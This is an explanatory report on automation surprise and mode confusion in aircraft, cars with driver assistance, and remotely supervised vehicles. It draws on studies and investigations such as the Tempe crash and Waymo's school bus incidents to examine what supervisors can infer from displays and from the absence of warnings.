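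The four successful pilots probably also looked at the label, which would mean that 13 pilots looked and only four acted. An instructor who judged awareness by eye movements would have been wrong about the other nine. Mumaw and Billman add that, across all the planted problems, very few of the pilots who looked at the incorrect information corrected it.

The eye tracker could not show why. A pilot may look at a label while listening to the radio or thinking about something else. Expectation bias may also play a part, since a pilot who has read the correct code on hundreds of flights may not notice a different one. Some pilots may have read the code correctly without knowing it meant the aircraft would stay level.

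In the earlier 737 simulator, some pilots took several minutes to realise that they had lost the radio beam guiding their descent, even though its symbols had disappeared from a display they were looking at.

### When looking harder cannot help

Some displays lack the information a pilot needs to tell what the automation is doing. Asaf Degani and his colleagues developed a way to find them by treating the machine and the user's idea of it as two state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for which event leads from one state to another. The real machine follows all its rules, but the user's version can follow only the events that the user notices and the states that the display reveals. Problems arise when the two stop matching in a way that affects the task.

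Let d(s) be what the display shows in state s, and let T(s, e) be the state that the machine enters from s when event e occurs. The display is inadequate for a task if there are two states, s and t, and an event, e, such that

d(s) = d(t), but T(s, e) and T(t, e) differ in a way that matters for the task.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives a simple example from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set his car's cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast down through a curve into a busy junction. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over, and he lost control as the car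 sped into the junction. Luckily, no other cars were there.

The car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. The driver could see only whether its switch was on.

| State | Cruise control | What controls the speed | Switch | What happens at 40 mph with the driver's foot off the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | Off | Car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | On | Car keeps slowing |
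| 3 | On, 40 mph stored, disengaged by braking | Driver | On | Car keeps slowing |
| 4 | On, engaged at 40 mph, overridden by the accelerator | Driver | On | Cruise control takes over and holds 40 mph |
| 5 | On, engaged and active | Cruise control | On | Cruise control holds 40 mph |

Degani was in state 4 and expected the car to behave as it would in state 2. In both states, the switch is on, the driver's foot is on the accelerator and the car is doing 60, but lifting the foot has different results. Even a driver who had memorized the table and watched the switch constantly could not tell which result to expect. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the switch gives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, here between states 2 and 4.

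The driver could still remember setting the speed ten miles earlier, but Andre and Degani exclude memory from their test because they think a display should show the current state without it. The test is therefore strict enough to fail some displays that people use without trouble on most days. This strictness is easier to justify in a cockpit, where one pilot may have to interpret the result of a button the other pressed.

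A light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would solve Degani's problem, because it would be lit in state 4 and dark in state 2. But the driver couldn't use it to tell state 2 from state 3, which respond differently when the driver presses "resume". In state 3 the car returns to 40 mph, while in state 2 there is no stored speed to return to. Whether a display passes the test therefore depends on the task, and designers can check this on paper before an accident happens.

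A display can give pilots the information they need and still present it badly. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots used the same window to set either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same there, although they are very different descents. The cockpit did indicate which one was in use, but a busy pilot could easily misread it.

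### Display, attention or training

The formal test suggests an order for diagnosing a mode error. Investigators would first ask whether a pilot who understood the automation perfectly and looked at everything could have known what it would do. If not, the display is at fault. Otherwise, they would check whether the actual pilot looked, and then whether that pilot understood what they saw.

In the 747-400 study, four pilots corrected the VNAV problem, so the label contained enough information for someone who read and understood it. Seven of the others never looked at the label, which suggests a failure of attention. The nine who looked may have lacked knowledge or may not have taken in what they saw. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open.

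There is strong evidence that many pilots lack the necessary knowledge. Mauro and colleagues gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and analysed 178 pilots' explanations of what had happened. When an aircraft turned too late to join the radio beam leading to a runway, 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. The cause is familiar because a pilot flying by hand can make the same mistake. The figure was only 49% when an aircraft did not respond to a new altitude because it was already levelling off, a behaviour that hand flying does not prepare pilots for. It was 21% when VNAV missed a required altitude.

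Neither flying hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the scores. The VNAV question was rather vague, which may have lowered scores on it, but the overall pattern suggests that pilots do not learn this simply by flying. Mauro and colleagues also point to a problem with the displays, which do not show pilots the computer's calculation of whether the aircraft can meet an altitude restriction. The cockpit does not always warn them when the calculation shows that it can't.

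Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) put more emphasis on attention. In *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, they argue that airlines had treated monitoring as a secondary task and never properly taught it. They cite a study of 200 incident reports in which 30% of monitoring errors occurred while a crew member was programming the flight management system. US Airways, where two of the three worked, renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and told crews never to have both pilots programming at once. Its instructors also introduced subtle automation failures in the simulator. Trainees usually missed them at first but had learned to watch for them by about the third session. The airline was still looking for a way to measure whether the programme worked.

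Display, attention and training also affect one another. Pilots look at the mode strip when they expect it to change, so a pilot who misunderstands the automation will look at the wrong times. If the display gives little feedback, the pilot has few chances to correct the misunderstanding. An investigator may correctly identify an attention failure and still need to explain why the pilot had no reason to look.

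### How often it happens

Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a 2026 article on an aviation website, reported that 145 airline pilots had averaged two mode confusions a year. It credited the survey to Joris Field. The figures match those of Albano and colleagues, who surveyed 145 pilots in Brazil in June 2021 and found an average of 2.01 a year (95% confidence interval ±0.40).

Answers varied widely around the average. A third of the pilots reported no mode confusion in their last year of flying, and just over half reported one to three instances. One pilot reported more than 20 but also described such events as rare, so that count may be a mistake. Most respondents flew the Boeing 737, and the researchers recruited partly through an association of crew members at one airline, Gol, so the result is not a reliable estimate of the rate among airline pilots in general.

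Pilots named approach as the phase of flight most prone to confusion, followed by go-around and descent. They most often named the vertical navigation (VNAV) submodes as the source. In 81 cases the confusion did not affect the flight. Forty pilots said they had to correct the vertical path, and 12 had an unstable approach or had to go around.

In an earlier survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot experienced about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. They asked a broader question than the Brazilian survey did, because automation can surprise a pilot who knows which mode it is in. The difference between two and three surprises a year is therefore weak evidence that Brazilian and Dutch pilots differ.

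Surveys of this kind can count only the confusions that pilots noticed. In the Dutch survey, 89% of the pilots who answered the question said they had discovered their latest surprise themselves, but a pilot who held a wrong belief about the mode for ten minutes and then changed modes for another reason would have had nothing to report. The 747-400 pilots who looked at the wrong label discovered their mistake only because the aircraft later failed to descend.

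### Whether "mode confusion" explains accidents

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, argue that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situational awareness" explain nothing and only blame the operator. The same objection can apply to "mode confusion". If investigators conclude that a crew lost track of the mode, and their only evidence is that the crew let the aircraft fly too slowly, they have renamed what happened without explaining it.

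De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complicated system they only partly understand. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if overtrust were the main problem, a surprise should reduce trust considerably, but 59% of pilots reported no change. Pilots also blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. Because real malfunctions are rare, De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these answers as misunderstandings of automation that was working properly.

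Their evidence for the second account is weaker than they suggest. The pilots said the system had malfunctioned, and nobody checked whether it had. The comparison of causes also appears to use two different denominators. Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, at 19%, seems to be a share of the 180 reported surprises, while excessive trust, at 12%, is a share of all 315 causes that pilots named. Pilots named excessive trust 38 times, equal to 21% of the surprises, so it was about as common as lack of knowledge.

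Their objection to the labels does not depend on those numbers, and researchers who use the term "mode awareness" partly agree with it. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, a full-mission simulator study of pilots and cockpit automation, Sarter and Woods (2000) write that a lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem. Mumaw and Billman mention an industry analysis of 18 events in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In all 18, the crew's attention had shifted away from the flight path beforehand. But further analysis of such events also found poor alerts, faulty data and weak understanding of the automation, so "inattention" alone would not have fully explained them.

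Mode confusion is a real explanation only when there is separate evidence of what the pilot believed. In the 747-400 study, the experimenters knew which submode was active, where each pilot looked and how each pilot thought the submodes worked. Accident investigators rarely have all of that. The account of the Bangalore crash relies on inference about what the pilot thought, but it also identifies the mode, the input that activated it and the 200-foot rule that made that input dangerous. A designer could change that rule without knowing what the pilot believed.

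## When no warning is taken as proof that the system has seen the danger

A driver supervising an assisted car often has to judge what the car has detected from the fact that nothing has happened. Many cars now have Level 2 automation, which keeps them in their lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Suppose the driver sees a van standing in the lane ahead, and the car neither slows down nor sounds a warning. The driver may reason that the car would have given a warning if it couldn't cope, so it must be dealing with the van.

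That reasoning is sound only if the car would have given a warning had it missed the van. It usually would not, because a van the car hasn't detected doesn't trigger a warning.

### What silence is worth

The table gives the likelihood ratio of silence for three imaginary cars. In each case the driver can see the hazard and starts out 90% sure that the car has detected it.

| What makes the car give a signal | Chance of silence if it detected the hazard | Chance of silence if it missed the hazard | Likelihood ratio | Driver's confidence after silence |
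|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither detecting nor missing a hazard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Detecting a hazard (signals 90% of the time) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 47% |
| A fault that makes it miss hazards (signals 80% of the time) | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 98% |

Silence from the first car is not evidence either way. Silence from the second car, which resembles a simple collision warning system, should make the driver more worried. Only the third car's silence is reassuring, and for that the car needs some way to check its own sensing. A car can test for a blocked camera fairly easily, but it is much harder to test for an object that the software has wrongly dismissed.

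Real cars also slow down for many hazards without issuing a warning, which moves the second car's ratio back towards 1. Designers have good reason to keep warnings rare, because people learn to ignore constant alerts like those at Washington. But the more warnings designers suppress, the less people can infer from the absence of one.

### Why a good record proves little about a rare object

Drivers also rely on how well the car has driven so far. Suppose a stationary object appears in the lane on one trip in 10,000. A car that never detects such objects would still have a 99% chance of completing 100 trips without meeting one. The faultless record would be certain if the car always detected them, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.01. A driver who was 50% sure that the car could detect stationary objects should still be about 50% sure after 100 faultless trips, and only about 52.5% sure after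 1,000.

The number of such objects the car has met matters far more than the number of trips. Even a run of 30 successful detections is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a car that misses almost one in ten. Drivers seldom know how many of these objects the car has met, and a driver who steers around one never finds out whether the car would have stopped.

A system's good record also leads people to watch it less closely. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes this as automation complacency, a drop in performance that occurs when a person doesn't monitor an automated system well enough. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Complacent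 drivers may miss a hazard because they are looking elsewhere, but drivers who take the lack of a warning as proof that the system has seen the hazard can fail to act even when they are looking straight at it.

### Drivers who watched the object and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road was enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

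The main result comes from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed the same drivers' reactions in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The test car, a Volvo XC90 with a safety driver in the back seat, followed a robot-controlled car around a rural road circuit near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. People simulated the test car's automation, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz.

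Sixteen of the drivers received written instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers told all the drivers to supervise continuously, explained the system's limits and gave examples of things they would have to intervene for, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received a reminder. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

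The object came into view as the test car came over a crest, about 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The lead car soon hid it again, then swerved aside when the test car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The test car did not brake or give any warning. Objects like this were a limitation that the researchers had told the drivers about, so the car was not malfunctioning.

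Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended. All but one driver looked at the road throughout the last two seconds.

The drivers hit the stationary car, an inflatable dummy, about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30, against 13 of 46), so they probably didn't hit the bag just because they thought it not worth avoiding. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel clearly did not solve the problem, and it made no obvious difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. With groups this small, the requirement might still help or harm somewhat, since a 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a crash rate about 17 percentage points lower to one 25 points higher.

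### What they were waiting for

Gustavsson and colleagues asked the drivers afterwards what they had been thinking. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise, and 77% said they had not realised, or had realised too late, that they needed to act. They did not say that the lack of a warning had convinced them. They seem to have expected the car to act from the start, and the lack of a warning gave them no reason to change their minds.

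The timing of their reactions fits this account. After the event, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it, and all 21 who crashed were among the 46 who gave high ratings. The high-trust drivers and the 26 low-trust drivers first showed surprise at almost the same time, about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the typical high-trust driver began steering only 1.10 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.91 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.81 seconds.

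None of the drivers who crashed braked. About half of them never began to steer, and about a third never touched the wheel. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the object, only 6 braked, and the rest avoided it by steering alone.

An object seems to expand as it gets closer, and Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that someone driving manually acts once this expansion exceeds what they expect. On their account, someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more expansion first, because the object would look the same if the car were about to respond. They cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows a car to match the traffic ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had never expected the car to brake for them.

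Trust cannot fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The trust ratings may also be unreliable because the drivers gave them after the event. A driver who had just hit the object may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing, and one who had steered around it may have reported low trust.

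Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that designers should keep trust low enough that drivers respond, but not so low that drivers stop using the system. A general reduction in trust would be a crude remedy, because a driver can reasonably trust a car to stay in its lane and still doubt that it will detect a stationary object, and that doubt would have prevented these crashes.

### Tempe: five seconds of unreported detection

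In Tempe, a car's software detected a woman in the road, but the operator got no sign of this until just before the car hit the woman. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo XC90. The system was meant to do all the driving on a mapped route, while one operator watched the road and took over in an emergency. The woman, who was pushing a bicycle, began to cross where there was no crosswalk.

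The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
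| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, its designers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

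The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph. The woman died at the scene.

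The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not whether the software had classified an object correctly or was switching between labels. So for the first 5.4 seconds after the software detected the woman, a normal display and no sound were equally likely whether or not it had classified her correctly. The car did sound alerts for other problems. About 19 minutes earlier, one sounded because the automated system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Experiences like this could teach an operator to expect an alert when the car needs help, although there is no evidence that this operator reasoned that way.

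Unlike Victor's drivers, who watched the road but misjudged the car, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors.

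The record behind that complacency was long. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, none of which involved the car hitting a pedestrian. But operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and part of their job was to intervene when necessary. The record was therefore much stronger evidence of how safely the car and its operators had driven together than of what the software would do if an operator was not looking.

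An earlier alert might have changed the outcome. Uber had the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In simulations that assumed perfectly working sensors, Volvo found that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the automatic braking would have avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo systems on and removed the one-second delay.

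### What drivers learn from training and experience

Training can affect how people supervise a car without affecting how they respond to a surprise. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people accurate or inaccurate training on what their car's steering assistance could do. On public roads, drivers who were told the system could do more took their hands off the wheel more often, whether or not the system was that capable.

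On a test track, each driver then faced either a drift out of the lane or a slow vehicle that suddenly came into view. Neither the training nor the car's actual ability affected how quickly they responded. But there were only about a dozen drivers for each combination of training, ability and event, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Several drivers who met the slow vehicle relied on the adaptive cruise control instead of braking. This was more reasonable than waiting in Victor's experiments, since adaptive cruise control is designed to slow the car for slower traffic.

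The surprise made drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before. But their reported trust was high throughout, rose over the session and did not change significantly after the surprise. A survey of trust would therefore not have shown the change in how they supervised the car.

More recent work suggests that drivers have some of their mistaken ideas before they get into the car. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, observed 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg in a car with two kinds of automation. Volvo's Level 2 system required the driver to supervise it, while a simulated Level 3 system let the driver stop watching the road until the car prompted them to take over. The drivers had received written and in-car explanations, and they used two displays, one designed by the researchers to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.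 With both displays, drivers left out necessary actions, took wrong ones and confused the modes. The researchers attribute much of this to preconceptions about automated driving.

A study of sixteen drivers and two displays cannot rule out that a better display would have helped. But preconceptions about silence are dangerous in a car that has both Level 2 and Level 3 modes. In Level 3, the car is supposed to tell the driver when it needs help, so the absence of a request is some evidence that all is well. In Level 2, the driver has to notice the need without being told. A driver who applies the Level 3 rule in Level 2, or is mistaken about which mode is active, will draw the wrong conclusion from silence.

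*I use it too liberally*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's study of drivers' reflections on partial automation, connects misuse with badly calibrated trust. But the driver's remark in the title suggests that misuse does not always come from ignorance, since some people know they are relying on the car too much.

### From the test track to the road

Every driver in Victor's experiments met an obstacle that the car could not handle, at a moment the experimenters had chosen, so the 28% crash rate does not show how often drivers crash on real roads. The lead car was the only other traffic, and the drivers knew they were in a study. Some may have assumed that the people in the back seat would not let them hit anything dangerous. If so, waiting was more sensible than it looked, and drivers on a highway would not wait as long.

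Other features of the experiments probably made drivers more careful than usual. They had just received instructions, an experimenter was watching them, and they had used the automation for only half an hour, whereas owners may use theirs for years.

The simulated automation also drove more smoothly than many real systems. Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to steer more and trust the car less if it wanders in its lane or sometimes leaves it. The results may therefore apply better to very good assistance systems than to clumsy ones, and could become more relevant as cars improve.

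*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared people who were driving with people who were supervising. When a hazard developed, the supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision. There was only one isolated difference in how soon drivers and supervisors first looked at a hazard, and the researchers suspected it was a false positive. As on the test track, the delay seems to have come after people saw the hazard. But a simulator is no more dangerous than a test track, so this doesn't show how people behave when a mistake could kill them.

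### Driver monitoring

One reply is that cars should monitor their drivers and make sure they pay attention. The Tempe crash is a good argument for this. Uber's car already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In less than a year before the crash, the company had identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. After the crash, it installed a system that alerts the operator and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Such a system would almost certainly have detected this operator's repeated glances at her phone.

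Most of the drivers who crashed in Victor's experiments were already looking at the road in the final seconds, so monitoring of that kind would not have helped them then. Checks that drivers are holding the wheel have a similar weakness, because a driver can pass them and still expect the car to stop for a stationary van. Drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describe having to nudge the wheel to pass these checks, and one said it was hard to do so without sometimes switching off the automation by accident.

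Better monitoring might identify such drivers earlier. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the test-track participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had spent little time looking at the road ahead, been slow to look back after a reminder, or kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. A simple camera system would count that steady stare as good attention. An algorithm that combined all three signs very accurately identified the drivers who crashed. A car with an eye tracker could run it continuously, then warn the driver or withdraw some of the assistance. But an algorithm developed on 54 people may do worse on others, and a car that withdraws assistance from attentive drivers will annoy them.

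Even a perfect driver monitor would leave the driver no better informed about the car. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and needs an active driver to lead. Under the second approach, the driver would share control throughout the trip, so they would already be steering when an obstacle appeared.

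## Supervising vehicles and aircraft from a distance

A remote supervisor sees only what the vehicle transmits, whereas a driver who misjudges what an assisted car has detected can still see the road. The supervisor may be watching a camera picture while the software relies on a different sensor, and the scene may have changed before the picture arrives.

### What distance removes and adds

A pilot on board can feel a new vibration, hear the engine change and notice movement at the edge of the windshield. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025) that pilots of uncrewed aircraft lose most of these cues. They interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial operators, about times when a person had to intervene in automated flight.

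Three of the nine described stepping in because of a developing fault that the system had not yet reported, so a remote pilot can sometimes work out that something is wrong before any alarm. But the interviews covered only events that had not ended in a crash or other bad outcome. This excluded any case in which a pilot missed an unreported fault and lost the aircraft, so the interviews cannot show how often remote pilots notice such faults. In four of the nine cases where the aircraft did raise an alarm, the cause was a failed air data sensor. These sensors supply airspeed and altitude, so the pilot also had reason to doubt some of the readings needed to interpret the alarm.

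Distance can also remove shared context. Much of what outsiders know about the people who help driverless vehicles comes from letters that seven companies, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), sent to US senator Edward Markey. The robotaxi company Waymo explains in its letter that an agent usually deals with a car's request in seconds, returns to a general pool and then takes a request from a different car. An agent who joins a scene this way may not know whether a bus on the screen stopped five seconds or five minutes ago.

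If video takes d₁ to reach the agent, the agent takes r to respond and the response takes d₂ to travel back, the vehicle acts on information that is d₁ + r + d₂ old. The link delays matter a great deal when the agent is steering remotely, because a car at 35 mph travels about 4.7 metres in 300 milliseconds. When the agent is answering a question, r is usually much larger than d₁ and d₂. Waymo gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, the information is 5.3 seconds old for an American centre and 5.5 for one abroad. In either case, a child walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than seven metres in that time, or about two traffic lanes.

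A letter to the companies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warned that what a remote operator sees may already be out of date. That concern is justified, but judging by the arithmetic, the agent's thinking time probably contributes more to the delay than the network does. The letter cited research showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office's report on the companies' answers, goes further and suggests that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice.

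When the link drops completely, the supervisor has to predict what the vehicle will do based on how it is programmed. Waymo, Nuro and Motional say their cars will find a safe place to stop or otherwise reach a safe state. A supervisor who knows this can reasonably infer what a car that has stopped transmitting is doing, provided its sensors still work.

### Who needs to know what about whom

Drury, Riek and Rackliffe, in *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* (2006), divided the awareness involved in operating unmanned aircraft into parts. They thought Endsley's three-level definition was too broad for this work. An operator may know exactly how high an aircraft is above the ground but not that it is about to hit another one. Describing that operator's awareness as "good" or "poor" hides the problem.

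Their general scheme covers any number of people working with any number of aircraft.

| Who is aware | Of whom | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Aircraft | Identity, present and predicted position, nearby weather, health, other status, programmed logic, mission and progress, and how far to trust each of these |
| Person | Other people | Their locations, identities and activities |
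| Aircraft | People | Their commands, and any limits that may require it to change or refuse a command |
| Aircraft | Other aircraft | Commands given by other aircraft, their plans, and exceptional faults or weather affecting them |

An operator may need to know where the aircraft is relative to points on the ground, terrain, other aircraft and targets. What people need to know also depends on their role. An air traffic controller needs full awareness of where the aircraft is and will be, but only some awareness of its health and programming. A pilot flying nearby needs to know its position mainly when it would affect the pilot's own route.

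The third row covers the information given to the aircraft. No part of the scheme specifically covers what the aircraft's sensors have detected around it, although the operator's trust in the data comes close. This omission mattered little for an aircraft that mostly followed programmed waypoints. An overseer of a driverless car would want another entry for which objects the car has detected and how it has classified them.

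Drury and colleagues tried out the scheme on notes from a 10-day course in which seven Air Force personnel who had never flown a drone learned to fly the Desert Hawk. The aircraft is battery-powered, weighs seven pounds and has a four-foot wingspan. On each flight, one student supervised the mission from a laptop and another watched the sensor picture.

The researchers listed ten incidents or types of incident in which the pilot had trouble completing a mission. Four were crashes, three of them related to weather. The students could not tell how strong the wind was around the aircraft, which someone on board would have felt at once. In another case, the aircraft was stuck circling and its operator did not realise. One student chose a landing zone on top of a building after zooming in so far that the map became pixelated.

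Two problems recurred. One camera used a mirror that inverted the picture and reversed the controls, which the students sometimes forgot. The two displays also showed different altitudes for the same aircraft, a problem the crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 also faced. During a night flight with two aircraft, each ground station showed only its own aircraft, so the students shouted questions and ran between the stations to avoid a collision.

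Drury and colleagues used these results to recommend that the interface show wind speed and depict positions better. The observations support those changes but do not show how common each problem was, because the researchers recorded difficulties but not successful flights, and sorted them into their own categories. They also accept that better information would not have prevented every incident.

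### A car that asks about a school bus

In remote assistance for driverless cars, the car's software often determines when a human looks at the car, whereas drone operators choose when to look at the aircraft. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents respond when a car sends a request rather than watching the cars continuously, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

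This arrangement lets a few people help many vehicles. But a lack of alerts from a car is no more reassuring to a remote agent than to a driver, because the car will not request help with a hazard it has not detected.

The agent learns more from a request, as an incident in Austin, Texas, illustrates. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms on the driver's side. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

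Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The prompt shows that the software had detected enough to treat a school bus with active signals as possible, but not whether it had detected the flashing lights, the stop arms or only a large yellow vehicle, or what probability it assigned to each answer. Waymo says its cars may request more context even when they could proceed confidently, so an agent cannot safely conclude from a question that the car is very unsure.

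The wording also combined two questions. An agent could answer "No" after deciding that the vehicle was not a school bus, or after recognising a school bus but seeing no active signals. The car received the same word in both cases, so the answer was as ambiguous as the lone "wheels up" indicator. Separate questions would have shown which part the agent disagreed with, which the car could have compared with its own data.

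The weight the "No" deserved depends on the probability the software had already assigned to active signals. Suppose that probability was 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. A "No" would multiply the odds of 9 to 1 by 0.05/0.95, lowering the probability to about 32%. A car that drove on would be breaking the law almost one time in three. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would lower the probability to 5%. Even that may be too high, since driving on could kill a child and waiting a little longer would only cause a short delay.

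The NTSB's account does not describe what the agent could see. The agent may have had live video or a still image, from one camera or several. Passing vehicles could have briefly hidden the stop arms, and a still image could have been taken between flashes of a light. The agent might also have seen other drivers go past and taken this as a sign that the bus was not picking anyone up. The NTSB has not said how long the agent looked or why the agent answered "No".

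Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and a lag of a fraction of a second would matter little while a bus stood still long enough for several vehicles to pass.

It is also uncertain how much the agent's answer caused the car to move. The Markey report says the car relied on the agent's incorrect information, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. That order makes reliance likely, although Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before, and no wrong answer from an agent is known to have caused those incidents.

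### Three explanations for the same mistake

Waymo has explained earlier incidents in two different ways. In the case that led to the first federal investigation, in October 2025, a car drove slowly around the front of a bus while students were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company said the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle, which would mean its sensors could not have detected them.

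Two months later, Waymo reported a software defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and moved off to clear its path. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour caused this. The cars had detected the bus but responded to it wrongly.

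In all these cases, a parent on the pavement would have seen a car stop or slow near a bus and then drive past it. The parent could not tell whether the car had missed the signals, misjudged the situation or received a wrong answer from the agent in Michigan. Engineers need to know which it was, because a better camera position would not correct a wrong rule about blocking buses, and neither moving the camera nor correcting the rule would stop an agent's mistake.

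Waymo finished installing its software correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the correction. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions" behind the incidents.

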